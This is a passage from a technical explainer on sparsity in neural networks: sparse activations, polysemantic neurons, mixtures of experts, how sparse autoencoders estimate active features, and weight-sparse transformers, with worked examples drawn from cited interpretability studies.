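A low count alone does not show that the data has sparse features or that the network has separated them. The inference seems plausible because, if the world consists of many things that are rarely present, a network that has learned to recognise them should have many neurons that rarely fire.

Li and colleagues tested whether sparsity requires such data, using ViT and a collection of 14 million labelled photographs. They first replaced some or all of the labels with random ones, so a photograph of a dog might be labelled "teapot". With all labels random, the earlier layers became sparser than in normal training and the later ones denser, but in each layer fewer than 10% of the neurons fired. They then kept the original labels and replaced each photograph with random pixels. The share of neurons that fired again stayed below 10% in every layer.

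A network could still respond to random data by memorising it, and a neuron that recognises a single training image would fire very rarely. In a third experiment, the researchers paired random images with random labels and generated new pairs throughout training, so that the network never saw a pair twice and could not memorise them. The middle layers became considerably denser, with nearly 10% to 20% of neurons firing, but this was still far below the 50% at the start.

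Random pixels contain no dogs, edges or textures, and nearly every pixel is nonzero, so the low counts in these experiments can't come from sparse features in the data. The experiments show that a low count doesn't require natural images or meaningful labels. A low count in an ordinary model therefore doesn't prove that its data has sparse features, let alone that individual neurons correspond to them. This doesn't make the data irrelevant, since each change affected the level of sparsity in some layers.

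The researchers suspect that training itself is responsible, and they prove a result about its first step. For squared error, the argument is short. Let y be the target, vᵢ the column of V that belongs to neuron i, and hᵢ that neuron's output. If the neuron fires, the slope of the error ½‖Vh − y‖² with respect to hᵢ is

vᵢ · (Vh − y)

Before training, the columns of V are random, average to zero and are uncorrelated with one another and with the target. On average, every term in this product then cancels except one:

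average slope = hᵢ × (average squared length of vᵢ)

This is positive whenever the neuron fires, so a step of gradient descent lowers the neuron's output, on average, whatever the target is. A neuron with random outgoing weights adds noise to the network's output, and the quickest way to reduce that noise is to make the neuron fire less strongly. Once the neuron's sum on some input falls below zero, ReLU also blocks the gradient from that input, so the input no longer raises the sum.

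Li and colleagues prove a similar result for cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models. Both results apply only at the start of training, because V depends on the targets after the first update. The measured decline in T5-Base continues for some time before levelling off, but the theorem doesn't explain where it stops. The direction of the trend can also depend on the activation function. With more training data, Luo and colleagues' ReLU models became sparser while their SiLU models became denser. A count made halfway through training may therefore be misleading.

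Sparse firing may still be useful for other reasons. When Li and colleagues allowed only 128 neurons per layer to fire in ViT, its accuracy on a smaller set of photographs was 74.83%, compared with 74.85% without the limit. After training with 80% of the labels replaced at random, the restricted network reached 30.80% accuracy and the ordinary one 25.35%. The restricted network also coped better with noisy images. These results concern robustness, and a network can be more robust without any of its neurons having a clear meaning.

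### One neuron for two features

Even if the data has sparse features, sparse firing does not necessarily give each feature its own neuron. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study from Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe several attempts to build language models without superposition by training them to have sparse activations. In the most extreme version, only one neuron could fire at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. The researchers give no figures for these models, so it is unclear how many neurons were polysemantic, but they do give a small calculation that shows why polysemanticity remains.

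Suppose there are four features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present on each input, all four are equally common, and each is followed by its own token. The model has a single neuron, which either fires or doesn't, so it can make only two different predictions. Cross-entropy loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct token.

- If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token with certainty when the neuron fires, at a loss of zero. On the other three-quarters of inputs it has to spread its prediction evenly over three tokens, at a loss of ln 3. The average is (3/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.82.
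- If the neuron fires on A or B, the model always has two equally likely tokens to choose from. The loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on every input.

The second option has the lower loss, so training favours a neuron that responds to two unrelated features. The loss is lower because the neuron's state gives more information about the next token. Without the neuron, the loss would be ln 4 ≈ 1.39. A neuron that fires on a quarter of inputs reduces it by 0.56, and one that fires on half of them reduces it by 0.69, the most that any on-off signal can achieve.

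The same losses arise in a layer with two neurons. The loss is 0.82 if one neuron responds to A and the other to B, C and D, and 0.69 if each responds to two features. Population sparsity is 50% in both cases because exactly one of the two neurons fires on each input, but only the first case has a monosemantic neuron.

This is a different kind of polysemanticity from the earlier example with the feature directions (2, 1) and (1, 2), where a linear formula could recover both features from the two neurons. Here, the model has merged the two features. The neuron's output is the same for A and B, so no later layer can use it to tell them apart.

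The result depends on how common the features are. If A is present on half of the inputs and B, C and D on a sixth each, a neuron that fires only on A fires half of the time. The monosemantic neuron then has the lower loss, 0.55 compared with 0.61 for a neuron that fires on A or B. But features in text are usually much rarer. In the training data of Bricken and colleagues, only 0.13% of tokens were in Arabic script. A neuron reserved for such a feature would almost never fire and would provide very little information, so training can reduce the loss by combining that feature with others if neurons are scarce. If each of the four features in the example had its own neuron, the loss would be zero and merging features could not reduce it.

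The choice of loss also matters. Bricken and colleagues note that with squared error, the polysemantic and monosemantic solutions may do equally well. They do in the example if the model has to output 1 for the correct token and 0 for the other three. When the neuron fires only on A, the squared error is 0 on a quarter of inputs and 2/3 on the rest, for an average of 1/2. When it fires on A or B, the squared error is 1/2 on every input. If some features matter more than others, the monosemantic solution can even have the lower squared error. The argument therefore applies to ordinary language models, which train on cross-entropy, but not to every network with sparse activations. Sparse autoencoders, for instance, usually train on squared error.

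### Does rare firing predict an interpretable neuron?

The calculation shows that sparse firing doesn't guarantee a clear meaning. Neurons that fire rarely could still be easier to interpret on average.

A neuron's firing rate alone doesn't show whether it responds to one feature or several. A neuron that responds to four unrelated contexts, each making up 0.5% of the text, is silent on 98% of tokens, while one that responds to a single common feature, such as "this text is in English", might fire on most of them. In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer language model, which has 512 ReLU neurons, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and another responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Bricken and colleagues suggest that languages are well suited to sharing a neuron because they hardly ever occur together. Sparse features can therefore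 make it easier for neurons to be shared, which is the opposite of what a simple reading of a low count suggests.

A direct test would be to sort the neurons of one layer by firing rate and check whether people, or another model, can explain the rarer ones better. The closest result in *Towards Monosemanticity* compares neurons with the latents of a sparse autoencoder. The language model Claude wrote an explanation of when each unit is active, then used it to guess whether the unit makes a given next token more likely. The unit strongly promoted half of the tokens, and the other half were random, so guessing by chance would give 50%. Claude's average accuracy was 58% for neurons and 74% for latents.

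The neurons' score is only a little above chance, which is further evidence against treating individual neurons as units of meaning. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sparse firing. An autoencoder learns its latents separately, can have many more of them than there are neurons, and doesn't tie them to the neurons' axes. Any of these differences could account for part of the gap.

There is also some evidence for the weaker claim. Li and colleagues cite *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), an experiment with a different activation function, as showing that enforced sparsity raises the percentage of interpretable neurons. This is compatible with the findings of Bricken and colleagues, who deny only that sparsity produces fully monosemantic language models. A higher share of interpretable neurons is a reason to look at sparse models more closely, but we can't infer from how rarely a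 neuron fires what it means, or even that it has only one meaning.

### Mixtures of experts

Mixtures of experts are the most common models that people call sparse, and there the word refers to how many experts run on each token. The experts are blocks within each layer, and a small network called a router selects a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, runs 8 of the 128 experts in each layer, or 6.25%. The share of parameters active for each token is higher, about 3 billion of 30 billion, or 10%, because some parts of the model, such as attention, run on every token.

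Neither percentage measures weight sparsity, because the idle experts' weights are nonzero. The model still has to store them, since the next token may need them.

The percentages don't count firing neurons either, because an expert that runs doesn't use all of its neurons equally. Szatkowski and colleagues applied their method inside the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B and found critical sparsity comparable to that of dense models, with large differences between experts. If half of the neurons in each selected expert are negligible, sparsity is 50% when we count only the experts that ran, but about 97% when we count all 128. Both figures are correct, so anyone comparing such a model with a dense one needs to state which figure they are using.

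The router also fixes part of the population sparsity in advance, because it selects 8 experts for every token, easy or difficult. In a ReLU block, the number of firing neurons can vary. Luo and colleagues compared a mixture of experts with an ordinary transformer of the same size, trained on the same amount of data. When the two had equal shares of active neurons, the ordinary transformer predicted text better. Both models had only 0.1 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the large mixtures of experts in use today.

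Might the division into experts at least make the network easier to interpret? Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, looked into this by adding experts to the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, which compress sparse features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them. A router chooses which experts do the compressing. The researchers compared four networks with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions in total:

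| Network | Experts | Dimensions per expert | Experts active per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Mixture A | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Mixture B | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Mixture C | 20 | 1 | 5 |

The dense network represented the most features per dimension, and networks with more experts represented fewer. This is because features in different experts occupy separate dimensions, so they cannot interfere within the same hidden vector. The dense network's extra superposition made its reconstructions somewhat more accurate, though the gap narrowed as the number of experts increased.

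Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that greater network sparsity, by which they mean a smaller ratio of active to total experts, makes models more monosemantic. The comparison above supports only part of this. The ratio is 25% in mixture A, 20% in B and 25% again in C, so it can't explain why superposition decreases from A to C. The number or size of the experts is the more likely cause. In a second set of experiments, the researchers always ran one expert and increased the total from one to at most three. This lowered the ratio, and superposition again tended to decrease, but the additional experts also gave the network more total dimensions.

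The study also uses "monosemantic" in an unusual sense. The researchers state that by "more monosemantic" they mean "less superposition", which, as explained earlier, doesn't rule out polysemantic neurons. Their experts don't have privileged axes, because no nonlinearity acts on the compressed vector. Rotating that vector would change what each entry responds to but leave the reconstruction the same. Such a rotation is impossible only in mixture C, where each expert has a single dimension.

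The findings seem to conflict with the one-neuron example of Bricken and colleagues, but they don't refute it. The neurons in that example are polysemantic even though the model has no superposition, so reducing superposition wouldn't make them less polysemantic. The example also depends on cross-entropy loss, while the toy mixtures train on squared error, for which Bricken and colleagues make no such claim. Training a mixture of experts on next-token prediction and examining the individual neurons inside its experts would provide evidence relevant to both.

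## Estimating how many features are active, and what the estimate depends on

Researchers have to infer features before they can count them. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the features are known, so we can compare an estimate with the right answer, but even there the count can be wrong.

### Five features in two dimensions

The input x has one entry per feature, and S is again the probability that an entry is zero. The network compresses x into a shorter vector h and then reconstructs x from h:

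h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature. To reconstruct a feature, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction, adds the bias b and applies the ReLU.

When Elhage and colleagues compressed five features into two dimensions at S = 0.9, the five directions formed a pentagon, with 72° between neighbours.

A regular pentagon can recover a single feature of strength 1 exactly, if the directions have the right length L and the bias has the right value. The active feature's own sum has to be 1, and the sums of its two neighbours have to be 0:

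L² + b = 1

L² cos 72° + b = 0

The solution is L² = 1/(1 − cos 72°) ≈ 1.447 and b ≈ −0.447. The remaining two features are 144° away, where the dot product is −1.171, so the ReLU sets them to zero as well. The results are less reliable when two features are active:

| Active features, each at strength 1 | Reconstruction of features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 (72° apart) | 1.447, 1.447, 0, 0, 0 |
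| 1 and 3 (144° apart) | 0, 0.447, 0, 0, 0 |

In the last row, the sum for feature 1 is 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −0.171, and the sum for feature 3 is the same, so both features disappear. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.447 from each. The bias subtracts 0.447, which leaves 0.447, so feature 2 appears to be present even though it was absent.

A better decoder would not solve this problem. The directions of features 1 and 3 add up to 0.618 times the direction of feature 2, so features 1 and 3 at full strength produce the same h as feature 2 at strength 0.618. A rule that selects the explanation with the fewest active features would wrongly select feature 2.

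Such collisions are rare if the features are sparse enough. Two or more of the five features are active on about 8% of inputs when S = 0.9, but on 81% when S = 0.5.

The values 1.447 and −0.447 are exact only for a feature at strength 1. With these values, a single feature weaker than 0.309 produces no nonzero output. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, worked out the pentagon for inputs with one active feature whose strength is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. They found a critical point of the loss, where its slope is zero, at a length of 1.170 (1.370 when squared) and a bias of −0.282. When one feature is active, this network gives three nonzero outputs if the feature's strength is 1 (because both neighbours come out at 0.14), one if it is 0.5, and none if it is 0.2.

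### Sparse features and dense neuron activity

If we place the first feature of the exact pentagon on the first axis, the five features produce these hidden vectors at strength 1:

```
feature 1: ( 1.20,  0   )
feature 2: ( 0.37,  1.14)
feature 3: (-0.97,  0.71)
feature 4: (-0.97, -0.71)
feature 5: ( 0.37, -1.14)
```

Four of the five features make both hidden coordinates nonzero. No two feature directions are a multiple of 90° apart, so at most one can lie on an axis, and rotating the axes can't reduce the number below four. When one of those four features is active alone, feature sparsity is 80%, but both hidden coordinates are nonzero.

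These coordinates are not strictly neurons, because the toy model doesn't apply a ReLU to h. But a layer of neurons also has fewer neurons than features, so superposition spreads some features over several neurons. The sparse features that make superposition worthwhile can therefore leave many neurons active on inputs that contain very few features.

The mismatch can be much larger than in the pentagon. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-coordinate activations from 3,200 features with random directions for one of the experiments in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. On average, 20 features (0.6%) were active, while practically every coordinate was nonzero.

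The number of features that can be active at once still has a limit. In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) study whether the same ReLU decoder can identify which features are on when each is either on or off. For n features with well-spread directions in d dimensions, they prove that the decoder almost always succeeds on random combinations of up to roughly d/log n active features. If it has to succeed on every possible combination, the limit is roughly √d. With 10,000 dimensions and a million features, these limits are about 700 and 100, ignoring constant factors. The first limit depends on n only through log n, so a network can represent very many features as long as few are active together.

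We can't infer from overlapping directions alone that features rarely occur together. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) points out that features may also share dimensions because they are related. The days of the week, for example, may lie in a common plane that represents their order.

### How a sparse autoencoder estimates features

For a trained language model, researchers have only h. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) estimates both the directions and the strengths:

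z = ReLU(E(h − c) + e)

ĥ = Dz + c

The encoder matrix E and the biases c and e turn the activation h into a longer vector z. Each entry of z is the strength of one latent, and the matching column of the decoder matrix D is that latent's direction. These columns form the dictionary, and the reconstruction ĥ is a weighted sum of them plus a constant.

The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record h at one layer for every token.
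2. Train the autoencoder on these recordings so that ĥ is close to h and few entries of z are nonzero.
3. Run it on new text and count the nonzero entries of z for each token. The average is the L0 of the latents.

There are two main ways to keep z sparse in the second step. The older one adds a penalty to the loss:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The coefficient λ sets how strongly training penalizes the use of latents. The columns of D need a fixed length, because otherwise the autoencoder could halve every strength and double the length of every column, which would lower the penalty without changing ĥ.

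The other method is TopK, which keeps the k largest entries of the encoder's output and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then ‖h − ĥ‖², with no sparsity penalty. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) used this version on a transformer trained on neural recordings.

A small example shows how much the count depends on these settings. Suppose an activation consists of four features with strengths 1, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.04, and the dictionary contains exactly those four features' directions, which are orthogonal and have length 1. With a penalty of λz, the best value z for a feature of strength a minimises (a − z)² + λz, so z = a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. The error in the table is the squared error as a share of the activation's squared length.

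| Setting | Strengths of the four latents | L0 (latents) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 32% |
| λ = 0.2 | 0.9, 0.2, 0, 0 | 2 | 2.6% |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.95, 0.25, 0.03, 0 | 3 | 0.8% |
| TopK, k = 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 8.9% |
| TopK, k = 2 | 1, 0.3, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.7% |

The true count is four throughout. The penalty also shrinks the strengths of the latents that remain active, so it gives a larger error than TopK at the same L0.

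### Imposed and measured counts

With TopK, the experimenter chooses L0 before training. If 32 latents are active per token, that is because k was set to 32, and the count would be the same for any network. The BatchTopK variant keeps the largest entries across a batch of tokens, so the count can vary between tokens, but the experimenter still sets the average.

With a penalty, L0 is an outcome of training, but λ controls it. The same is true of JumpReLU autoencoders, which set values below a learned threshold to zero and adjust sparsity through a coefficient in the loss. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) note in *Sparse but Wrong* that anyone training an SAE must choose a target L0, whichever method they use. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, trained autoencoders with L0 values from 80 to 320 on the same layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. Each dictionary had 73,728 latents, so the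 active share ranged from 0.11% to 0.43%. These figures depend on the chosen L0 and don't measure how many features are active in that layer.

We can learn something about the network from how well the autoencoder reconstructs the activations at a given L0. If 20 latents reproduce nearly all of h, a sparse description of that layer exists. If the error remains large with 20 latents, that dictionary doesn't provide one. Experiments with known features show that even a sparse description with a small error can consist of the wrong features.

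### Checking estimates against known features

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, looked for a better measure than the raw count. They generated activations from a known number of active features and decomposed them by sparse coding, which searches for the best strengths for each activation directly instead of training an encoder. The raw count of nonzero strengths was too high. Two other measures were more accurate:

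- The average coefficient norm divides the sum of the strengths by the largest strength. For strengths of 4, 4, 2, 0.1 and 0.1, the raw count is 5, but this measure gives 10.2/4 = 2.55, because the two tiny strengths barely contribute.
- The normalised loss also adds the reconstruction error, divided by λ, to the sum before dividing. An incomplete decomposition therefore can't achieve a low value simply by leaving things out.

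Both measures were close to the true number when it was below 20, but levelled off above that. Deng and colleagues then applied the normalised loss to the token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer) of several small language models. The values were much lower than for random Gaussian vectors and fell in the range where the measure had worked on artificial data. In four small BERT models, the activations were sparsest in the first and last layers.

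These results support the view that the activations are sparse sums of directions, but the estimated number of active features depends on that view being correct. Deng and colleagues also warn that their measures may become less reliable when features greatly outnumber dimensions, because sparse sums then start to look Gaussian. Language models may be in this situation if they rely heavily on superposition.

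Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested how a wrong L0 affects the features an autoencoder learns. They generated activations from 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions, with some features more likely to occur together than others. On average, 11 features were active. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, it learned many features correctly but mixed others. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features.

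At an L0 of 5, the autoencoder with mixed latents had a lower mean squared reconstruction error (2.73) than one that the researchers built from the true features (4.88). When there are too few latents, a latent that covers two features which often occur together reduces the error more than a latent for one of them. Comparing reconstruction errors at a fixed L0 is a common way to choose between autoencoders, but here it would lead researchers to reject the correct dictionary.

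Raising L0 later in training doesn't fully repair the damage from starting too low. Autoencoders that started with an L0 of 2 and moved gradually to 11 still had many incorrect latents, whereas those that started at 20 recovered.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to find the right L0 without knowing the features, by measuring how similar the dictionary's directions are to one another. Latents that mix the same features point in similar directions, and in the toy model the average similarity was lowest at the true L0. They report that in Gemma-2-2B the method gives an L0 close to the one at which latents best detect known properties of text, and conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low. The method is a useful guide, but detecting chosen properties well doesn't establish how many features are active in the model.

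An SAE with the right L0 can still learn the wrong features. In their experiment with 3,200 features, Korznikov and colleagues trained four types of SAE with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, both matching the data. They first made all features equally common. They counted a feature as recovered if the direction of at least one latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. Three of the types explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, one of the three, recovered only 3 of the 3,200.

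TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, even though its counts were usually wrong because it activates 20 latents on every input and the true number was 20 on only about 9% of inputs. BatchTopK had the right average number of active latents, but nearly all of its directions were wrong. An accurate L0 therefore doesn't imply accurate features, or vice versa.

Korznikov and colleagues then made some features far more common than others, which they consider more realistic. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, almost exclusively the most common ones. Rare features contribute little to the average error, so giving them latents does little to reduce the training loss. A rare feature without a latent is never counted, even if it is important on the few inputs where it is active.

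### Latents that fire on many tokens

The average L0 equals the sum of all latents' firing rates, so a few frequent latents can make up much of it. Suppose that in a dictionary of 16,384 latents, 50 fire on 30% of tokens and the rest on 0.2%. The frequent latents contribute 50 × 0.3 = 15 to the average L0 and the others about 33, so 0.3% of the dictionary accounts for almost a third of the average L0.

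SAEs do contain such latents, which researchers call dense. Because SAEs are meant to find sparse features, dense latents might be a mistake of the training procedure, which would be a reason to leave them out. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) tested this possibility on latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens.

They took an SAE trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, near the end of the model, and removed the directions of its dense latents from the model's activations. A new SAE trained on what remained had far fewer dense latents. As a control, they instead removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents, and the new SAE again learned many dense ones. The result was the same for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. If the training procedure alone produced dense latents, they should have reappeared in the first case too. Something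 in the removed dense directions is therefore active on a large share of tokens.

Many dense latents also come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies above and below a midpoint. One is active above the midpoint and the other below it. Counting latents then gives two features that are each active part of the time, though we might prefer to count one feature that is almost always active.

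Sun and colleagues found plausible roles for several groups of dense latents. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text, and it makes sense for every token to carry this information. Others raise or lower the probability of all tokens starting with a certain letter. One such latent, for the letter R, fires on 16% of tokens.

The evidence is stronger for a group linked to the model's confidence. These latents lie mostly in directions that have little direct effect on which token comes next. Removing some of them from the activations changed the entropy of the model's predictions much more than removing randomly chosen latents did. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens. For the latents with the clearest effect, most of the change disappeared when the researchers held the scaling factor in the model's normalisation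 step fixed. This suggests that the model uses these directions to adjust its confidence through normalisation. Other latents in the group had negligible effects.

Another group of latents may not have a single fixed meaning. One pair switched between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. The researchers strengthened one latent or the other while the model continued a text, and a second language model judged which topic the continuation fitted. For the most effective pairs, the second model found the answer unclear in 2% to 5% of cases when it compared the continuation with examples from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. These latents may mark whichever topic is current, although they could also represent general properties that are hard to describe.

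Dense latents should therefore be included in the count, and the average L0 can be small even if some individual features are dense. However, most of these tests cover a single model, and they don't show that every dense latent has a function.

### Autoencoders trained on random networks

An SAE can find sparse, explainable latents even in a network that hasn't learned anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. They used TopK with k = 32 for both, so the L0 of the latents was the same by design and couldn't have revealed a difference between the trained and random models.

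The researchers then had a language model explain 100 latents from each SAE. Given an explanation and a text with some tokens marked, the language model had to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the latent. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Reconstruction quality was also often similar.

The test can detect a complete lack of structure. When Heap and colleagues ran a control that replaced each token's vector with fresh random noise at each occurrence, the scores fell to about chance and the SAEs reconstructed the activations poorly. A random network differs from this control because it always receives the same vector for the same token.

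One possible explanation is that the text itself is already sparse. Each position holds exactly one token from a large vocabulary, so a feature such as "this token is *the*" is sparse before any training. If a random network preserves the differences between tokens, an SAE can find latents for individual tokens, which are easy to explain. Heap and colleagues also found that random networks may create apparent sparsity. When they passed Gaussian noise through a small random network, SAEs could describe the output almost as sparsely as the output for truly sparse data. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

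Heap and colleagues did find one difference between the latents of trained and random models, which was how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as we would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. In random models it was generally lower and didn't increase with depth, and many latents responded to only one or a few tokens. The SAEs may have described the random networks correctly, but they were mostly describing the input.

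Other experiments have found clearer differences between trained and random networks. The explanation scores of Bricken and colleagues distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one, and Heap and colleagues found a larger gap in their smaller models. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that many meaningful concepts in language are sparse in the input, while useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be. On this view, comparison with a random network is particularly important for language models.

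Korznikov and colleagues made a related comparison, but randomised parts of the autoencoder instead of the language model. They trained some SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with the decoder's directions fixed at random values, some with a fixed random encoder, and some with decoder directions that could move only slightly from their random starting points. These baselines scored 0.87 on explainability and 0.69 on detecting known properties from a few latents, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72.

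The third baseline is only partly random. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting point. Two random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so this constraint leaves plenty of room for learning. In the other two baselines, half of the autoencoder could still learn. The comparison shows that a low L0 and good scores on these tests are not enough to identify latents with the model's features, though it doesn't prove that ordinary SAEs learn nothing.

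### What to report with the L0 of latents

An L0 depends on the autoencoder, the layer and the set of texts. Anyone who reports one should first say whether it was set in advance or resulted from training and, if it resulted from training, give the value of λ. What a reader can conclude from the L0 also depends on three other facts.

The first is the size of the dictionary, which readers need to turn the count into a percentage. Two autoencoders can also have the same L0 when one uses a separate latent for each feature and the other has a larger dictionary with latents for common combinations of features.

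The reconstruction error shows how much of the activation the count leaves out. In the experiments with 3,200 known features, 20 active latents left 29% of the variance unexplained, and the count excluded any features in that remainder. An L0 of 20 therefore means something different at 71% explained variance than at 99%. The error should be measured on text that the autoencoder wasn't trained on, since an autoencoder can fit its training data better than new text.

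An estimate should be reported with the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights, because the dictionary depends on it. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies that found SAEs to be highly sensitive to their settings and starting weights, and two seeds can produce dictionaries with many different latents. With TopK, every seed gives the same L0, so a matching L0 is not evidence that two autoencoders learned the same features. It is better to train several autoencoders with different seeds and compare their directions as well as their average L0.

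A usable description of one of the autoencoders in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* might be "BatchTopK, layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, 73,728 latents, L0 set to 160, trained on 500 million tokens of web text, three seeds," followed by the explained variance and its spread over the seeds. The L0 of 160 is a setting of the autoencoder, so it doesn't establish that 160 features are active in Gemma.

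## Counting nonzero weights, and what a low count makes traceable

Counting nonzero weights requires no sample text or second network, because the weights are the same for every input. Anyone with the model's files can reproduce the count. For each matrix, we need the overall share of nonzero entries and the number in each row and column.

In the block V·ReLU(Kx), a neuron's fan-in is the number of nonzero entries in its row of K, which are its connections to the input. Its fan-out is the number of nonzero entries in the matching column of V, which are its connections to the output. In the four-neuron block from the start, the neurons have fan-ins of 1, 1, 2 and 2, and each has a fan-out of 1.

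A weight should count as zero only if it is exactly zero. Multiplying a row of K by 100 and dividing the matching column of V by 100 leaves the output of a ReLU block unchanged. A cut-off such as 0.01 could therefore class the same connection as present or absent, depending on an arbitrary choice of scale. Ordinary training rarely produces exact zeros, so sparse weights usually come from a procedure that sets weights to zero during or after training.

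The overall share doesn't show how the connections are distributed. Suppose a matrix connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 neurons, and 10,000 of its million weights are nonzero:

| | Evenly spread | Five hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Nonzero weights | 1% | 1% |
| Average fan-in | 10 | 10 |
| Median fan-in | 10 | 5 |
| Largest fan-in | 10 | 1,000 |
| Connections that lead to the five best-connected neurons | 0.5% | 50% |

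In the second network, most neurons are easy to trace, but five are connected to every input, and anything that passes through those five is as hard to follow as in a dense network. Inputs can be hubs too. If all 1,000 neurons are connected to the same ten inputs, every row of the weight matrix has only ten nonzero entries, so the row counts don't reveal that ten of the columns are full. A useful report therefore gives the largest fan-in and fan-out as well as the average.

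The share of nonzero weights across a whole model can also hide a dense matrix among sparse ones. Anyone reporting this share should state whether it includes biases, token embeddings and any parts the designers deliberately left dense.

### Few direct connections, many indirect ones

A low fan-in limits how many units a unit depends on directly, but the number of inputs it depends on indirectly can still grow quickly with depth. If every unit reads three units in the layer below, a unit in the first layer depends on 3 inputs, one in the second on up to 9, and one in the fifth on up to 3⁵ = 243. With fan-in k, the limit after L layers is kᴸ or the total number of inputs, whichever is smaller.

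Overlaps lower the number somewhat. In layers of 1,000 units with random connections and a fan-in of 3, a unit depends on roughly 205 inputs after five layers and 940 after ten. Although each matrix is 99.7% zeros, nearly every output depends on nearly every input after ten layers.

Several sparse layers can together perform a fully dense computation, as the 8×8 Hadamard matrix H from the earlier examples shows. H has no zeros, but we can multiply a vector by it in three sparse steps. The first step replaces each pair of neighbouring entries (a, b) with (a + b, a − b). The second does the same for entries two places apart, and the third for entries four places apart. Each step is a matrix with two nonzero entries per row, so 75% of its entries are zero, and after three steps each output depends on 2³ = 8 inputs. For a Hadamard matrix with 1,024 rows, ten steps are enough, each with 99.8%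 zeros. Measured by weight sparsity alone, this stack is extremely sparse, but it computes the same function as a single matrix with no zeros.

In a transformer, indirect dependence can grow even faster. A channel of the residual stream (one entry of that vector) receives contributions from every earlier block, and attention, which moves information between tokens, applies the same few weights at every position. An attention channel with only a few connections can therefore depend on the entire text.

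Sparse weights leave a researcher only a few connections to check at each unit. The researcher can follow three connections down from any unit, discard the irrelevant ones and continue. Whether this leads to an explanation of a behaviour depends on how many connections matter for it, which the weight count alone doesn't measure.

### Training transformers with very few weights

Most of the small Python models of Gao and colleagues have eight layers and a residual stream with 2,048 channels. After each training update, the training procedure keeps only the weights with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. This leaves every matrix with the same share of nonzero entries, about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

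A weight that has been set to zero can become nonzero again because the optimiser still calculates an update for every entry. For example, a zero that moves to 0.03 displaces a surviving weight of 0.02. Training starts with a dense network and gradually lowers the number of nonzero weights, usually over the first half of training. Each neuron and attention channel normally keeps at least four nonzero weights, which makes it less likely to die. There is no maximum, so some can still become hubs with many connections.

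The model includes a table that adjusts the next-token prediction based only on the current token. This table is deliberately dense, so the figure of 1 in 1,000 does not apply to it. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, it has about 4.2 million entries. The table is easy to interpret, and because of it the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens often follow each other.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks to find out whether sparse weights make behaviours easier to isolate. In each task, the model has to choose between two continuations. One task is to close a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for a circuit, a small part of the network, made up of nodes and edges, that can do the task by itself. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a block reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight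 between two nodes. A single neuron that reads one channel and writes to another makes a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

The search gives each node a switch. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation on the training data (mean ablation). An optimiser looks for the smallest set of nodes that still achieves a chosen loss on the task, typically 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer.

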